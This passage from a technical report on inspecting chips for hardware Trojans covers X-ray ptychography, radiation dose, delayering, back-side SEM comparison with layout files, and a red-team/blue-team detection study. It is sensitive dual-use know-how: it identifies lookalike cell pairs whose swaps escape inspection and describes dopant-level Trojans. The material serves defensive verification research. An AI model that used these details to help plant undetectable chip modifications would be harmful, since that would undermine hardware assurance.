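As images became sharper, depth of field became another limit. The formula for ψ_j treats the chip as a thin sheet that the wave crosses in one step. In a thick sample, the wave spreads as it passes through, so features at different depths blur into each other. Deng and colleagues give the usable depth as about 5(Δx)²/λ, where Δx is the resolution. At a wavelength of 0.2 nm, this is about 9 µm for a resolution of 18.9 nm but only 0.4 µm for 4 nm.

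To deal with this, the PSI team combined the views using an algorithm borrowed from optical microscopy. It computes how the wave would travel back through the sample, including how it would spread, rather than tracing each image back along straight rays. Aidukas, Phillips and Diaz (2024) report in *High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography* that this works for samples up to ten times thicker than the usual limit.

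With both improvements, they imaged a piece of a commercial chip from the 7 nm generation at a resolution of 4 nm, showing its design down to individual transistors. The best previous resolution for any sample was 7 nm, in a small volume, and the new method gathered data 170 times faster. The new resolution is enough to separate the most closely spaced wires on any chip now in production.

The piece scanned at 4 nm resolution was a cylinder less than 5 µm wide, which an ion beam had cut out of the chip. No published scan seems to have reached that resolution on a flat die. Depth of field would be one obstacle. The layers imaged in 2019 were about 4 µm thick, and at a tilt of 29° the beam would cross about 8 µm of them, 20 times the ordinary depth-of-field limit.

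### Results since the Swiss upgrade

The Swiss Light Source shut down on 30 September 2023 for a complete rebuild. Braun, Willmott and colleagues (2025) report in *SLS 2.0* that the new machine was storing its full beam by April 2025. The imaging station received its first X-rays that July. In AlphaGalileo's *X-rays bring high-resolution brain mapping within reach*, the PSI researcher Ana Diaz says she expects up to a hundred times as many coherent X-rays there, which would in principle allow scans a hundred times faster or larger.

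So far this is only a forecast. Holler's abstract for a January 2026 talk describes new beam optics and a fast shutter, but the chip result it cites is still the 4 nm one (Holler, 2026). The Paul Scherrer Institute has since had to postpone installing the mirrors, and it told users that it could not yet establish the beamline's performance. No chip scan from the upgraded station appears to have been published.

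Recent progress has come more from software. In *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*, Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that X-ray methods of this resolution are too slow for inspecting chips on a large scale. They propose adjusting the scan at each angle to suit the flat, printed layers of a chip, which would reduce scan time and radiation.

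*BeST* (2026) scanned a 40 nm microcontroller, a small commercial processor of the kind found in appliances, at PETRA III, a synchrotron in Hamburg. Its software builds the three-dimensional image directly from the measurements, using many small adjustable blobs. The 12.4 keV beam had twice the energy of the one used in the PSI scans, so it penetrated silicon much better.

Ptychographic images are calculated from diffraction patterns, so they depend partly on the algorithm used. *Coupled Stochastic Multigrid Reconstruction for Blind Ptychography* (2025) applied four algorithms to the same 812 patterns from a 65 nm chip. All four recovered the large structures and the diagonal wiring, but contrast and background texture in the phase images varied. This variation hardly matters for a wire 100 nm wide, but it could matter if two parties disagree over whether a faint feature is a Trojan or noise.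 Inspectors would therefore do well to keep the raw patterns and agree on the software before the scan.

### What "non-destructive" covers

Levi, a co-author of the 4 nm study, and his university have promoted ptychography as a way to check chips without destroying them. USC Viterbi's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits* (2024) describes the 4 nm result that way. PSI's account of the same experiment includes a photograph of the sample, a speck of chip on a gold-coloured pin. According to the caption, an ion beam cut it out. The table lists what researchers did to each chip before scanning it.

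| Experiment | Chip | Preparation | Part imaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early flat image in the review by Holler and colleagues | PSI detector chip, 110 nm | Silicon etched to 10 µm | 500 µm × 290 µm, in two dimensions |
| 2017 scan described by Robinson | Intel processor, 22 nm | Package removed; cylinder cut out | Cylinder about 10 µm wide |
| Deng and colleagues, logic chip | Non-production chip, 65 nm | Package removed; scanned at 300 µm, then polished to 240 µm | Small areas, in two dimensions |
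| Deng and colleagues, memory chip | Hynix memory, 32 nm | Upper wiring layers polished away in places | Small areas, in two dimensions |
| Holler and colleagues, 2019 | Logic chip, 16 nm | Bare die; silicon polished to 20 µm | Disc 40 µm across |
| Aidukas and colleagues, 2024 | Commercial chip, 7 nm | Cylinder cut out | Cylinder under 5 µm wide |
| *BeST*, 2026 | Microcontroller, 40 nm | Die exposed and thinned from the back | Selected region |

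None of these scans covered a die in its package, and no published ptychographic scan appears to have done so. Deng and colleagues came closest by first scanning their logic chip with no preparation other than removing it from its package. The 30 µm limit that Levi and Aeppli mention did not apply because it is specific to 6.2 keV X-rays. At 10 keV, about 9% of the beam passes through 300 µm of silicon.

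But the scan also shows why it would be difficult to image a chip inside its package. Scratches on the back of the silicon appeared as stripes across the image of the circuit, and the team had to polish them away to see fine features clearly. Moulding resin contains many small grains of glass and would disturb the beam far more. Solder is worse, since 100 µm of tin lets through fewer than one 10 keV photon in 10,000. More energetic X-rays would pass through, but the circuit would produce weaker contrast.

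The study's claim of a resolution better than 20 nm also needs care, because it is based on sharp edges that the team measured in a spot on the memory chip where polishing had removed most of the wiring. For the intact logic chip, the evidence is a calculation from the number of photons, which predicts 18 nm, and the wide angles at which scattered X-rays still reached the detector.

The researchers use "non-destructive" in a narrower sense than a chip buyer would assume. The X-rays leave the sample's structure in place, so the same sample can be scanned again or examined under another microscope. Delayering doesn't allow this, which is a disadvantage when two parties who distrust each other want to examine the same specimen in turn. Physics World's *Researchers see inside integrated circuits at high resolution* makes this distinction in its report on the 2017 scan, describing the imaging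 as non-destructive but the sample preparation as destructive.

The same ambiguity affects the tabletop instrument at NIST. In *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging*, Levine, Alpert and colleagues (2023) point out that they imaged a region without cutting it out of the larger circuit, but they had first built the platinum X-ray source onto the wafer.

### Radiation dose

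X-rays can also damage a chip without leaving visible signs. A thin insulating layer separates a transistor's gate from the current it controls. X-rays knock electrons loose in this layer and in the thicker insulators around the transistor. Most of the electrons escape, but some of the positive charges they leave behind stay trapped. The trapped charge shifts the threshold voltage, at which the transistor switches on, and can let current leak when the transistor should be off.

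Radiation dose is measured in grays (Gy), where one gray is one joule of absorbed energy per kilogram. The absorption tables of Hubbell and Seltzer allow a rough estimate of the dose from an ordinary tomography scan of a package. If the scan takes 1,000 views at 30 keV, and 10,000 photons per view fall on each 10 µm by 10 µm patch of the chip, the silicon absorbs about 50 Gy. A single X-ray image of the same quality delivers a thousandth of that. Scans deliver more if they resolve finer detail or use an unfiltered tube that emits many low-energy X-rays.

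Most logic probably survives such a dose. *Response of a Commercial 0.25 um Thin-Film Silicon-on-Sapphire CMOS Technology* (2022) reports that when transistors were exposed to 10 keV X-rays, their threshold voltages shifted by less than 0.17 volts, nearly all within the first 10 Gy, and leakage current stayed at or below 1 nanoampere. The paper describes the technology as stable up to 1,000 Gy. These transistors were old and large and had an unusual sapphire base, so the figure is only a rough guide to a modern processor.

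Flash memory is more delicate, because it stores each bit as a small electric charge that radiation can drain. Flash chips lose bits predictably enough that researchers have considered using them to measure radiation. *State-of-the-Art Flash Chips for Dosimetry Applications* (2018) found significantly more failed bits after X-rays than after gamma rays, most likely because heavy metals in the chip's wiring absorb X-rays strongly and pass energy to the memory cells next to them. If a monitoring device keeps its software or secret keys in flash, an inspector should X-ray the device before anyone loads them, or check every bit after the X-ray.

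Semiconductor Engineering's *X-ray Inspection Becoming Essential In Advanced Packaging* describes today's inspection machines as less damaging to components than earlier ones. The team that scanned an iPhone package was more cautious and classed its X-ray scan as destructive. Both positions are defensible because the damage depends on the dose and the part. Two parties who plan to use a device after X-raying it should agree on a maximum dose and record the dose it receives.

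Ptychography delivers a much higher dose. Deng and colleagues exposed their chips to 2,600 photons per square nanometre at 10 keV, or roughly 10 million Gy in the silicon. *Compensation for TID Damage in SOI Pixel Devices* (2015) covers X-ray tests of transistors up to 100,000 Gy, a hundredth as much. The damage may also depend on the dose rate, the subject of *Dose rate dependence of TID damage to 65 nm CMOS transistors* (2024), so results from slow exposures may not apply to a fast scan.

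The dose rises steeply as resolution becomes finer. In the formula that Deng and colleagues use, the number of photons needed to see a piece of copper grows as 1/t², where t is its thickness. If the piece also shrinks sideways, its area shrinks as t², so the exposure per unit area grows as 1/t⁴. If 20 nm detail requires 10 million Gy, 4 nm detail requires about 6 billion. 50 nm detail would need about 250,000 Gy, and 200 nm detail about 1,000, the level that the silicon-on-sapphire parts tolerated. At 200 nm, however, an inspector would miss most of the wiring inside a modern standard cell.

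A brighter synchrotron does not reduce the radiation dose the chip absorbs at a given resolution. Holler and colleagues predicted in *Chip Scan* that 10,000 times more coherent X-rays would allow a resolution of 2 nm in the same time that 19 nm had taken. The fourth-power rule gives nearly the same factor, about 8,000, but the chip also has to absorb the extra photons. Levi's forecast of a commercial sub-nanometre imaging service seems plausible in terms of source speed, but much less plausible if the chip has to work afterwards.

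X-ray exposure affects the chip's structure less than the transistors' electrical behaviour. Aidukas and colleagues say the silicon and metals in their sample have good radiation stability, meaning that the sample kept its shape well enough for a sharp image. Levi and Aeppli acknowledge that too much exposure deforms a chip, and Holler and colleagues expect their software to correct for small deformations. None of them reports testing whether a transistor still worked.

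A chip that has been through ptychography should therefore not go back into service. In most published experiments the chip is obviously unfit for use, because it has a piece missing or is thinner than a hair. The one arguable case is the unthinned die imaged by Deng and colleagues. They chose an unthinned die so that electrical tests would remain possible, since thinned silicon is fragile and sheds heat poorly, but they reported no such tests. Only the scanned patch receives the full dose, so the rest of the die might well still work. But an inspector would scan the parts that matter most, such as the circuit that holds the keys, and a few failed transistors there could disable the device. The die would also need a new package, and repackaging it would give a tamperer another opportunity after the inspection.

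## Delayering, electron microscopy and comparison with the design file

A scanning electron microscope (SEM) resolves details of a few nanometres, fits in an ordinary laboratory and can photograph one whole layer of a small die in a day or two. However, it images only material at or just below the surface, so an inspector has to destroy the chip to reach the deeper layers.

Electrical tests leave the chip intact, but they seldom apply the rare inputs that activate a Trojan. Testers can also measure side effects such as power use, but according to *JETC RE Tutorial* (2021), a guide to reverse engineering, the large variation between chips easily hides the effect of a small Trojan.

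### Opening the package

The first step is decapsulation, which removes the package material to expose the die, classically with acid. Vashistha and colleagues cut the die out of a smart card with a blade, dissolved the resin around it with a few drops of fuming nitric acid, and rinsed the die in acetone and isopropyl alcohol. The acid leaves silicon and gold intact but attacks copper, so it can dissolve copper bond wires.

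A laser burns the resin away faster, but its heat can damage the die, so operators usually stop just above the surface and finish with acid or plasma. Plasma, a gas of charged and highly reactive particles, does little damage to the wires but is slow. Oxygen plasma removes the resin but not the glass grains mixed into it, which the operator has to clear away separately. Milling cuts through anything, including a metal lid, but can crack the die.

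All four methods destroy evidence about the package. They may remove a rerouted bond wire or an extra component in the resin before anyone notices it, so an inspector who suspects the packaging plant should X-ray the part first.

### Delayering from the front

To delayer a chip from the front, the inspector photographs the top metal layer, removes it and the insulation beneath it, and repeats this for each layer down to the transistors. On a modern chip this takes ten or more rounds.

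Laboratories remove layers in three ways, often in combination. Polishing wears the die down on a rotating pad with a fine abrasive. Etching uses a liquid or a plasma that removes some materials faster than others. A plasma ion beam knocks atoms off the surface with heavy ions, usually xenon, while an added gas helps metal and insulation erode at similar rates. The beam gives the best control over depth, but only across an area a fraction of a millimetre wide.

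The main difficulty is keeping the surface flat. On the 130 nm chip that NIST researchers X-rayed, six circuit layers took up 3.3 µm, or little more than half a micrometre each. If polishing removes that much more from one side of a 2 mm die than from the other, the image shows one layer on the left and a different one on the right, and the inspector loses part of both. Too little etching leaves a film over the wires, and too much undercuts them until they come loose. The inspector cannot retry a failed step on the same chip because the layer is gone.

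Vashistha and colleagues estimate that full reverse engineering uses up 50 to 100 chips and takes months, because laboratories sacrifice many samples before they find the right recipe for a given chip.

### The shortcut from the back

An inspector who removes the plain silicon from the back of the die reaches the transistors first, without touching the metal. Puschner and colleagues milled away most of the silicon, then etched the rest with choline hydroxide, an alkaline solution that dissolves silicon much faster than the insulator behind it.

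Vashistha and colleagues instead left a film of silicon 1 to 2 µm thick, thin enough for the electron beam to penetrate. A bare die is slightly curved, and the curvature changes as the silicon comes off, so simple polishing would break through in some places and leave too much silicon in others. Their machine measured the die's shape with reflected light as it worked and adjusted the polishing to match.

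In the images, the lowest vias, which connect the transistors to the wiring, appear as bright spots because dense metal scatters more electrons. The trenches of insulator between the transistors appear grey, and the silicon appears dark. Each type of standard cell has its own arrangement of spots and trenches, which an inspector can use to tell most types apart.

An inspector can check every cell on the die from the back with one preparation and one set of images. As with infrared imaging, however, this view does not show rerouted signals or rewired spare cells. The front view shows these changes if the inspector photographs the right layers before destroying them.

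Vashistha and colleagues defend imaging from the back with a survey of published example Trojans, most of which alter the transistor layer. The survey supports their choice less than it appears to, because researchers wrote those examples to test other detection methods, and an attacker who expects an inspection from the back has good reason to alter the metal layers instead.

### Taking the photographs and joining them

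An SEM moves a focused beam of electrons across the surface point by point and records how many electrons come back from each. The operator chooses four settings:

- The beam voltage determines the depth. From the back, Vashistha and colleagues saw the active regions of the transistors at 5 kV, and at 10 kV also the gates and metal behind them.
- The field of view is the width of one image. A narrow field shows finer detail but needs more images.
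- The pixel count, together with the field of view, gives the pixel size. With 2,048 pixels across, a 100 µm field has pixels of 49 nm and a 20 µm field has pixels of 10 nm, but the narrower field takes 25 times as many images.
- The dwell time is how long the beam stays on each pixel. A longer stay reduces noise, but it also changes how much charge builds up on the surface, which can distort the image.

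Imaging a whole die takes thousands of overlapping images, called tiles. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* shows an image of a 65 nm chip assembled from 4,225 tiles. Neighbouring tiles overlap by 10% in the image set that Puschner, Moos and colleagues made public in *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*. Software finds features that appear in both tiles where they overlap and uses them to position each tile.

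Small errors add up across the picture. An average cell on the 28 nm chip in that set is 0.8 µm across, and the area of logic is about 1 mm wide, so an error of 0.1% in scale is enough to put the far edge off by a whole cell. The software would then compare each cell there with its neighbour's description. Puschner and colleagues found that shifting, rotating and scaling the layout did not make it fit, because stitching had pulled the picture into a slight trapezoid. They used a perspective transformation instead, which maps a point (x, y) in the layout to a point (x′, y′) in the picture:

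x′ = (ax + by + c) / (gx + hy + 1)  and  y′ = (dx + ey + f) / (gx + hy + 1)

The eight constants follow from four points that the inspector can identify in both.

### Recovering the circuit

An inspector who has a layout file can now compare it with the images. Without one, the inspector has to recover the netlist, which lists all the logic cells and the connections between them, and then work out what the circuit does. Recovering the netlist requires images of all the layers, often hundreds of gigabytes of data, and software that traces every wire.

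Software that traces the wires on one chip often fails on the next, even though the wires are bright lines on a dark background. Layers differ in shape and contrast, dust and delayering errors hide connections, and noise on dense chips can make two separate wires look joined. In *SAMSEM*, Gehrmann, Ricker and colleagues (2026) tackled this by retraining a general image-recognition model from Meta on SEM images of 48 metal layers from 14 chips. They penalised the model for broken and falsely joined wires as well as for wrong pixels, because a false connection matters to the circuit, unlike a ragged edge.

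The error measure counts broken wires, false connections, missed wires and falsely detected ones. A model trained on seven of the chips had an error rate of 0.72% on other images of the same chips and 5.53% on the seven chips it had not been trained on. The best earlier method that could be reproduced had error rates of 4.44% and 22.25%, respectively. This is a large improvement, though a netlist tolerates very few errors. If the 0.72% applied to each wire separately, a layer with a million wires would still contain about 7,200 errors.

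A layout file also helps catch tracing mistakes, because it shows where each wire should be. A mistake appears as a mismatch at a known place, which an inspector can check against the original image.

### A public test with four chips

The best public test of the back-side method is *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, in which Puschner and colleagues compared the four chips introduced earlier with their layout files. They had both the chips and the files because Thorben Moos had designed several chips as a doctoral student and had them manufactured.

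Nobody can add a Trojan to a finished chip, so the red team, whose job was to plant the changes, altered the design files instead. According to Ruhr University Bochum, Moos made the edits, and the blue team had to find them without knowing what or where they were. For the blue team, this is equivalent to comparing an altered chip with a clean file, because the chip and the file differ at the same spot either way.

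The red team changed ten cells at random positions in each chip's design file, always swapping a cell for another of the same size. In four of these places, the file listed inert filler where the chip had working logic, which imitated added logic. In the other six, it listed the wrong type of logic cell, which imitated a replacement. The 40 changes were spread among 3,410,580 cells.

The blue team's software read the position and type of every cell from the layout file, mapped the positions onto the stitched picture, and cut out a small image of each cell. It then ran two checks.

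The first was via detection, which looked for added logic. Filler cells need no vias, so a via where filler should be meant that the cell was something else. The software suppressed the noise in each image that should show filler, picked out bright spots of the right size, and checked that they stood out enough from their surroundings.

The second was template matching, which looked for replaced cells. For each cell type, the software took the first example it found on the chip as the template. It then laid the template over every other cell with the same label, shifted it to the best fit and computed the correlation between the two images:

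r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²]

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the brightness of pixel i in the template and in the cell, and ā and b̄ are the averages. Images that are identical or differ only in overall brightness give r = 1. The software flagged a cell if the match was too poor.

Some cell types look so similar that the correlation stays high even when one is swapped for another. The blue team reduced both images of these cells to their vias and matched only those, so that the large areas the two types share no longer affected the correlation.

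Taking the template from the chip itself means that the designer does not have to reveal what the inside of each cell looks like, and the published files contain only the outlines of the cells and anonymous labels. But it leaves a gap when a cell type occurs only once, because the software would compare that cell with itself. Dorschel and colleagues count the examples of certain cell types and find at least one such type on the 40 nm chip and one on the 28 nm chip. A drawing of the cell from the manufacturer's library would close this gap.

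### What the blue team found

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. The table gives the results for each chip, with false positives from both checks.

| Chip | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False positives, added | False positives, replaced | False positives per million cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 0 | 136 | 300 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 0 | 6 | 11 |
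| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 4 | 11 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 17 | 343 | 245 |

The table shows 517 false positives, 157 for the three older chips and 360 for the 28 nm chip, but Ruhr University Bochum attributes about 500 to the three older chips.

Added logic was easier to detect because a cell with vias looks quite different from one without. The three misses were all replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. The software also flagged 343 untouched cells on that chip as replacements, so it ranked at least 343 unchanged cells as more likely to have been replaced than the three it missed. A more sensitive threshold might have caught those three, but it would have raised even more false alarms.

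The detection rates are imprecise because they are based on so few changes. A method that missed one in six added cells on average would still find all 16 about 5% of the time. Finding three of six replaced cells at 28 nm is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere between about 12% and 88%.

A Trojan usually needs several altered cells, and an inspector has to find only one. If each replacement had an independent 50% chance of escaping detection, all five replacements in a five-cell Trojan would escape about 3% of the time. But the red team chose its replacements at random. A real attacker would look for cell types that are hard to tell apart, and the chances would then no longer be independent.

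The oldest chip has the highest false positive rate, nearly 30 times that of the 65 nm chip, so the rate does not simply rise as the cells shrink. Dorschel and colleagues point out that the thresholds were specific to each set of images, and that template matching is sensitive to uneven brightness and to the seams between tiles. A different laboratory could therefore get quite different numbers from the same chips.

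Dust also caused false positives. Puschner and colleagues report that debris or dust affected 161 of the 3.4 million cells. If the software flagged all of these, they account for about three in ten false positives. On the 28 nm chip, a single hair or speck can cover a whole row of cells. Analysts can immediately recognize flags caused by dirt, but they still have not seen the cell underneath. Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum expect better results with a clean room and microscopes built for imaging chips.

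The test covered only the standard cells. The published layout files leave out everything else, including the wiring, so the result provides little evidence about attacks on the metal or on other blocks such as memory. The blue team also knew that there was something to find, which a routine inspector would not know.

### False alarms on a chip of 100 million cells

All four chips had under 2.1 square millimetres of logic, and many commercial chips are far larger. Suppose an inspector uses the same method on a chip with 100 million cells, which would cover about 66 square millimetres at the density of the 28 nm chip. The number of false alarms to expect is

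360 / 1,467,851 × 100,000,000 ≈ 24,500

At the rates of the other chips, the number would be about 1,050 (65 nm), 1,600 (40 nm) or 30,000 (90 nm), so cleaner samples and better thresholds could save a lot of work.

An analyst has to check every flagged cell by comparing its image with several others of the same type and deciding whether the difference is dirt, noise, a seam, a manufacturing defect or a different cell. If dirt covers the cell, the laboratory has to clean the sample and take a new image, or examine the same spot on another chip. If the image shows a different cell, the analyst has to identify it and ask someone who knows the design what the change would do.

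At one minute per flag, the first look alone would take 410 hours, or about ten working weeks for one person. If the chip contained ten altered cells and the software caught seven, as it did on the 28 nm chip, the analyst would see one real change for every 3,500 false alarms. People tend to overlook targets that rare, so at least two analysts should check each flag independently.

Imaging a second chip from the same production run, and keeping only the cells flagged on both, would remove most of the false alarms. If false alarms were random, the chance of the same untouched cell being flagged on both chips would be 0.000245 squared, or about six in 100 million. In practice more cells would be flagged on both, because some cell types trigger false alarms on every chip. The inspector would also miss any real change that the software flagged on only one chip.

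When there is no time to check every cell, Dorschel and colleagues recommend ranking the cells by how much better some other type fits the image than the listed type does, and checking the most suspicious first. Analysts then examine the cells where they are most likely to find something, but leave the rest unchecked.

### Trojan Scanner and newer methods

Five years before Puschner and colleagues tested their four chips, Vashistha and colleagues proposed a similar inspection from the back of the chip, called Trojan Scanner. They had no layout file, so they used a slow, high-quality scan of a smart card chip as the golden reference. They compared it with a faster, noisier scan in which they had drawn changes, such as turning a NAND gate into a NOR gate. The University of Florida's *Lecture 11 Trojan Scanner* (2021) gives the chip's generation as 130 nm, which is older than any of the four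 in the later test.

The software aligned the two pictures, filtered out noise, reduced them to black and white, and filled small holes. It then compared them patch by patch using structural similarity, a standard measure of how alike two images are:

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

The μ terms are the average brightness of the two patches. σₓ² and σᵧ² measure how much the brightness varies within each patch, and σₓᵧ measures how much they vary together. The constants C₁ and C₂ keep the ratio stable when a patch is almost uniform. Identical patches score 1, and the software marked patches with low scores as suspicious.

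The faster scans produced false positives, mostly spots of a few pixels. Slightly shrinking all the marked areas removed many of these, but the final pictures still show some false positives and some missed changes. Vashistha and colleagues reported no detection rate. Both scans came from the same smart card design, and the changes existed only in the image files, so the experiment provides little evidence of how the method handles normal differences between two manufactured chips.

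Trojan Scanner compares whole images, so it requires a trusted image of the entire die. Puschner and colleagues needed only a list of which cell should be at each position. Their method compares images of cells taken with the same microscope on the same die, so differences in how two chips were prepared do not affect the result.

Dorschel and colleagues later improved the comparison by analysing the same images again using the exact positions of the vias. They found all 24 replaced cells. False positives fell from 343 to 91 on the 28 nm chip, but there were more than 5,000 on the 65 nm chip. At the new 28 nm rate, and with via detection unchanged, the chip of 100 million cells would produce about 7,400 false alarms instead of 24,500.

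Machine learning could reduce the number further, but it needs many SEM images with the wires, vias and doped regions already marked. Chip owners rarely release such images, because they reveal the design. In *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation*, Lee, Wilson and colleagues (2026) propose using artificial images. They trained one model to generate layouts resembling those of a smart card chip and another to turn the layouts into realistic SEM images. A third model, trained to mark the features using 5,000 of these artificial images, did better on real images than the same model trained on 350 real ones.

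That comparison may be too favourable. The project's 505 real images are 256 by 256 pixel crops from a single picture of 1,076 by 4,096 pixels, which has room for only 64 such crops without overlap. The crops must therefore overlap heavily, and unless the researchers used separate regions for training and testing, the models may have been tested on much the same circuitry they were trained on. The labels treated as correct also came from software, which Lee and colleagues rate as 99% accurate on metal but only 86% on polysilicon, the material of the transistor gates.

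Lee and colleagues intend owners to share only the third model, so that an outside laboratory can inspect chips without receiving any real images. They argue that anyone who extracted training data from it would recover invented layouts. Their statistical evidence is that the real and artificial images form separate groups, but some artificial images could still contain a small piece of the real layout.

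Another approach is federated learning, in which several laboratories train a model together, each using its own images and sharing only the resulting adjustments to the model. *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) applies this to SEM images of chips, apparently for the first time. Laboratories in rival states could in principle build a common inspection tool this way without showing each other their chips. However, an attack known as gradient inversion can partly reconstruct the training images from the shared adjustments.

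## Changes that images do not show

An inspection can miss an altered cell because the image is too noisy or dirty to show the difference, or because the altered cell looks identical to the original in that kind of image. A better microscope can help only in the first case.

Suppose two types of standard cell differ in their true appearance by an amount D, and random errors in the image have a typical size σ. Software can tell the two types apart when D/σ is well above 1. A cleaner sample or a longer exposure raises this ratio by reducing σ. If D is zero, the ratio stays at zero however small σ becomes, so a better image will not help.

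D also depends on the view. From the back of the die, an SEM shows little besides vias and trenches. Two cells with different functions must differ physically somewhere, but if they differ only in their wiring or doping, D is close to zero from the back. The inspector then needs to use a different view or measure something other than shape.

In the test with four chips, Puschner and colleagues missed three replaced cells, all on the 28 nm chip. They suspected both poorer images and a cell library with more cells that look alike, but ten random changes per chip were too few to test these explanations. Dorschel and colleagues reexamined the same images to decide between them.

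### Measuring how alike two cells look

Dorschel and colleagues reduced each cell to the positions of its vias. They built a clean model of every cell type in four steps:

1. Pick up to 50 examples of the type at random and turn them all the same way round.
2. Slide the examples over each other in pairs until as many vias as possible coincide. Two vias coincide if they are closer than half the chip's minimum feature spacing.
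3. Keep a via if it appears in most of the examples, and discard the others as noise.
4. Group the remaining points and take the centre of each group as the position of a via.

Averaging removes nearly all the noise. If the software finds a real via in only 80% of the images, the chance that it finds the via in half or fewer of 50 images is about two in a million. The researchers also checked every model by eye and had to redo fewer than 10% of them.

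The 28 nm images were so noisy that a simple brightness threshold no longer found the vias. The software instead treated each image as a landscape in which brighter pixels are higher, flooded it and slowly lowered the water. It counted a spot as a via if the spot remained a separate island for a long time as the water fell. This took 20 hours on a laptop, compared with 2.5 hours or less for each of the other chips.

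The researchers then scored how much each pair of models differed:

score = 1 − (vias that coincide) / (all vias in the two cells, counting each coinciding pair once)

In the paper's worked example, two versions of an OR gate have 16 vias between them, counted in this way. Twelve coincide, two are missing from one version, and each version has one via out of place. The score is 1 − 12/16 = 0.25. A score of 0 means identical patterns, and 1 means no vias coincide. A revised text of the paper reverses the scale, so the same pair scores 0.75.

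They scored only pairs of cells of equal width, because a cell of another width would not fit into the gap. They also left out pairs that perform the same function, since swapping those is of little use to an attacker.

### Lookalike cells in every library

All four libraries contained cells that had different functions but were nearly indistinguishable, and in three of them at least one pair had identical via patterns. The last column of the table gives the total number of cells on each chip that belong to such a pair.

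| Chip | Average score | Identical pairs | Functions | Cells in identical pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 0.65 | 1 | XOR and XNOR | 8,298 (1.8%) |
| 65 nm | 0.63 | None; the closest score 0.03 | XOR and XNOR | None |
| 40 nm | 0.63 | 1 | Constant 1 and constant 0 | 31 |
| 28 nm | 0.50 | 5 | Four of inverter and buffer, one of XOR and XNOR | 9,631 (0.7%) |

The two cells in each identical-looking pair have opposite functions. An inverter outputs the reverse of its input, while a buffer passes the input on unchanged. An XOR gate outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and an XNOR gate does so when they match. Such cells need much the same transistors, which probably explains why they look alike. In a layout study, Dorschel and colleagues found that swapping such cells could defeat a processor's protection.

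Their detector found every replaced cell in the earlier test, including the three that Puschner and colleagues had missed, so the 28 nm images must have contained enough information to catch those three. But none of the red team's random changes swapped one cell of an identical pair for the other.

Dorschel and colleagues therefore tested their detector on the ten most similar pairs of types on each chip. For each pair, they took every example of both types and measured how often the software accepted one type as the other. On the 28 nm chip, it failed on most swaps within the five identical pairs and became much more reliable from the sixth pair on. On the 90 nm chip, it failed only on the identical pair.

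The 65 nm chip had no identical pairs, but the detector still missed about half the swaps in two of the ten closest pairs, and up to about a fifth in the other eight, because bright specks in the images looked like vias. Averaging 50 examples removes such specks from the model of a cell type, but a Trojan may be a single cell, and the inspector has only one image of it. Better sample preparation and imaging should therefore reduce the misses at 65 nm, but would do little to reveal swaps within the identical pairs at 28 nm.

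An inspector might separate some of these pairs by delayering a second chip from the front and photographing the lowest metal layer. Dorschel and colleagues expect this to help with cells whose functions are very different, but to show little or nothing for XOR and XNOR, whose contacts are in the same places. However, they did not photograph that layer, and they limit their claim to the published images. Different wiring inside the cells could still be visible in that layer. The inspector would need to check only part of it, because on the 28 nm chip only 9,631 positions hold a cell with an identical-looking partner.

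Dorschel and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in newer chips, because tighter packing makes cells more regular. The evidence is thin because it depends on a single 28 nm library. The other three libraries show no steady trend, since the 40 nm library has the fewest close pairs. Dorschel and colleagues also cite a study of a 55 nm library that found no identical via patterns.

### Barring the ambiguous cells

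The designer can remove the problem before the chip is made by setting the design software to use neither cell of a look-alike pair. The software can usually build the same logic from other cells. If only the XNOR gate were barred, the design would still contain XOR gates, and an attacker could replace one with an XNOR gate from the foundry's library. With both barred, an XNOR gate anywhere on the chip would be where the inspector expects something that looks different.

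At 28 nm, the five pairs contain nine cell types, because one buffer belongs to two pairs. Each type comes in eight variants, so the list has 72 entries. Dorschel and colleagues measured what it cost to leave them out of a 28 nm design:

- 0.013% in area
- 0.047% in timing
- 0.022% in power

This overhead is negligible, but the design was a small processor core with a target speed of 50 MHz. Data-centre chips run at well over a gigahertz and have much less slack in their timing, so their overhead could be higher. It would have to be many times higher to matter for a monitoring device, which two states could design with this rule from the start. The rule does not help with existing AI chips that use the ambiguous cells.

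A manufacturer could give every cell type in its library a unique via pattern. Designers can check a library once, using either the manufacturer's drawings or images of a chip made with it, and the images are the better choice for anyone who distrusts the foundry.

The study covers four libraries and one imaging method, SEM from the back, and all the images come from one earlier project. No one manufactured the altered processor designs, so the prediction that they would pass inspection is based on images of the same cell types on other chips. The study also does not cover a hostile foundry, which could draw a new cell with the via pattern of a permitted one. Barring cells would not prevent this.

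### Changing the doping

A foundry can also change what a cell does without moving any vias or wires. Manufacturers dope silicon with elements such as phosphorus or arsenic to make it n-type, and with boron to make it p-type. Each transistor sits in a larger doped area called a well. The two ends of the transistor have the opposite type to the well, and the boundary between the types blocks current. If the foundry dopes an end to the same type as the well, the boundary disappears and that end is permanently connected to the well.

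In 2013, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues proposed making Trojans by changing only a chip's dopants in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*. Their example is an inverter that always outputs 1, whatever its input. Its metal, polysilicon gates, wells and the outlines of its doped areas are the same as in a normal inverter, and only the dopant masks differ. A foundry can also weaken a transistor without disabling it by doping only part of its area. The researchers point out that a similar technique is already sold as protection against copying, so manufacturing such a chip is feasible.

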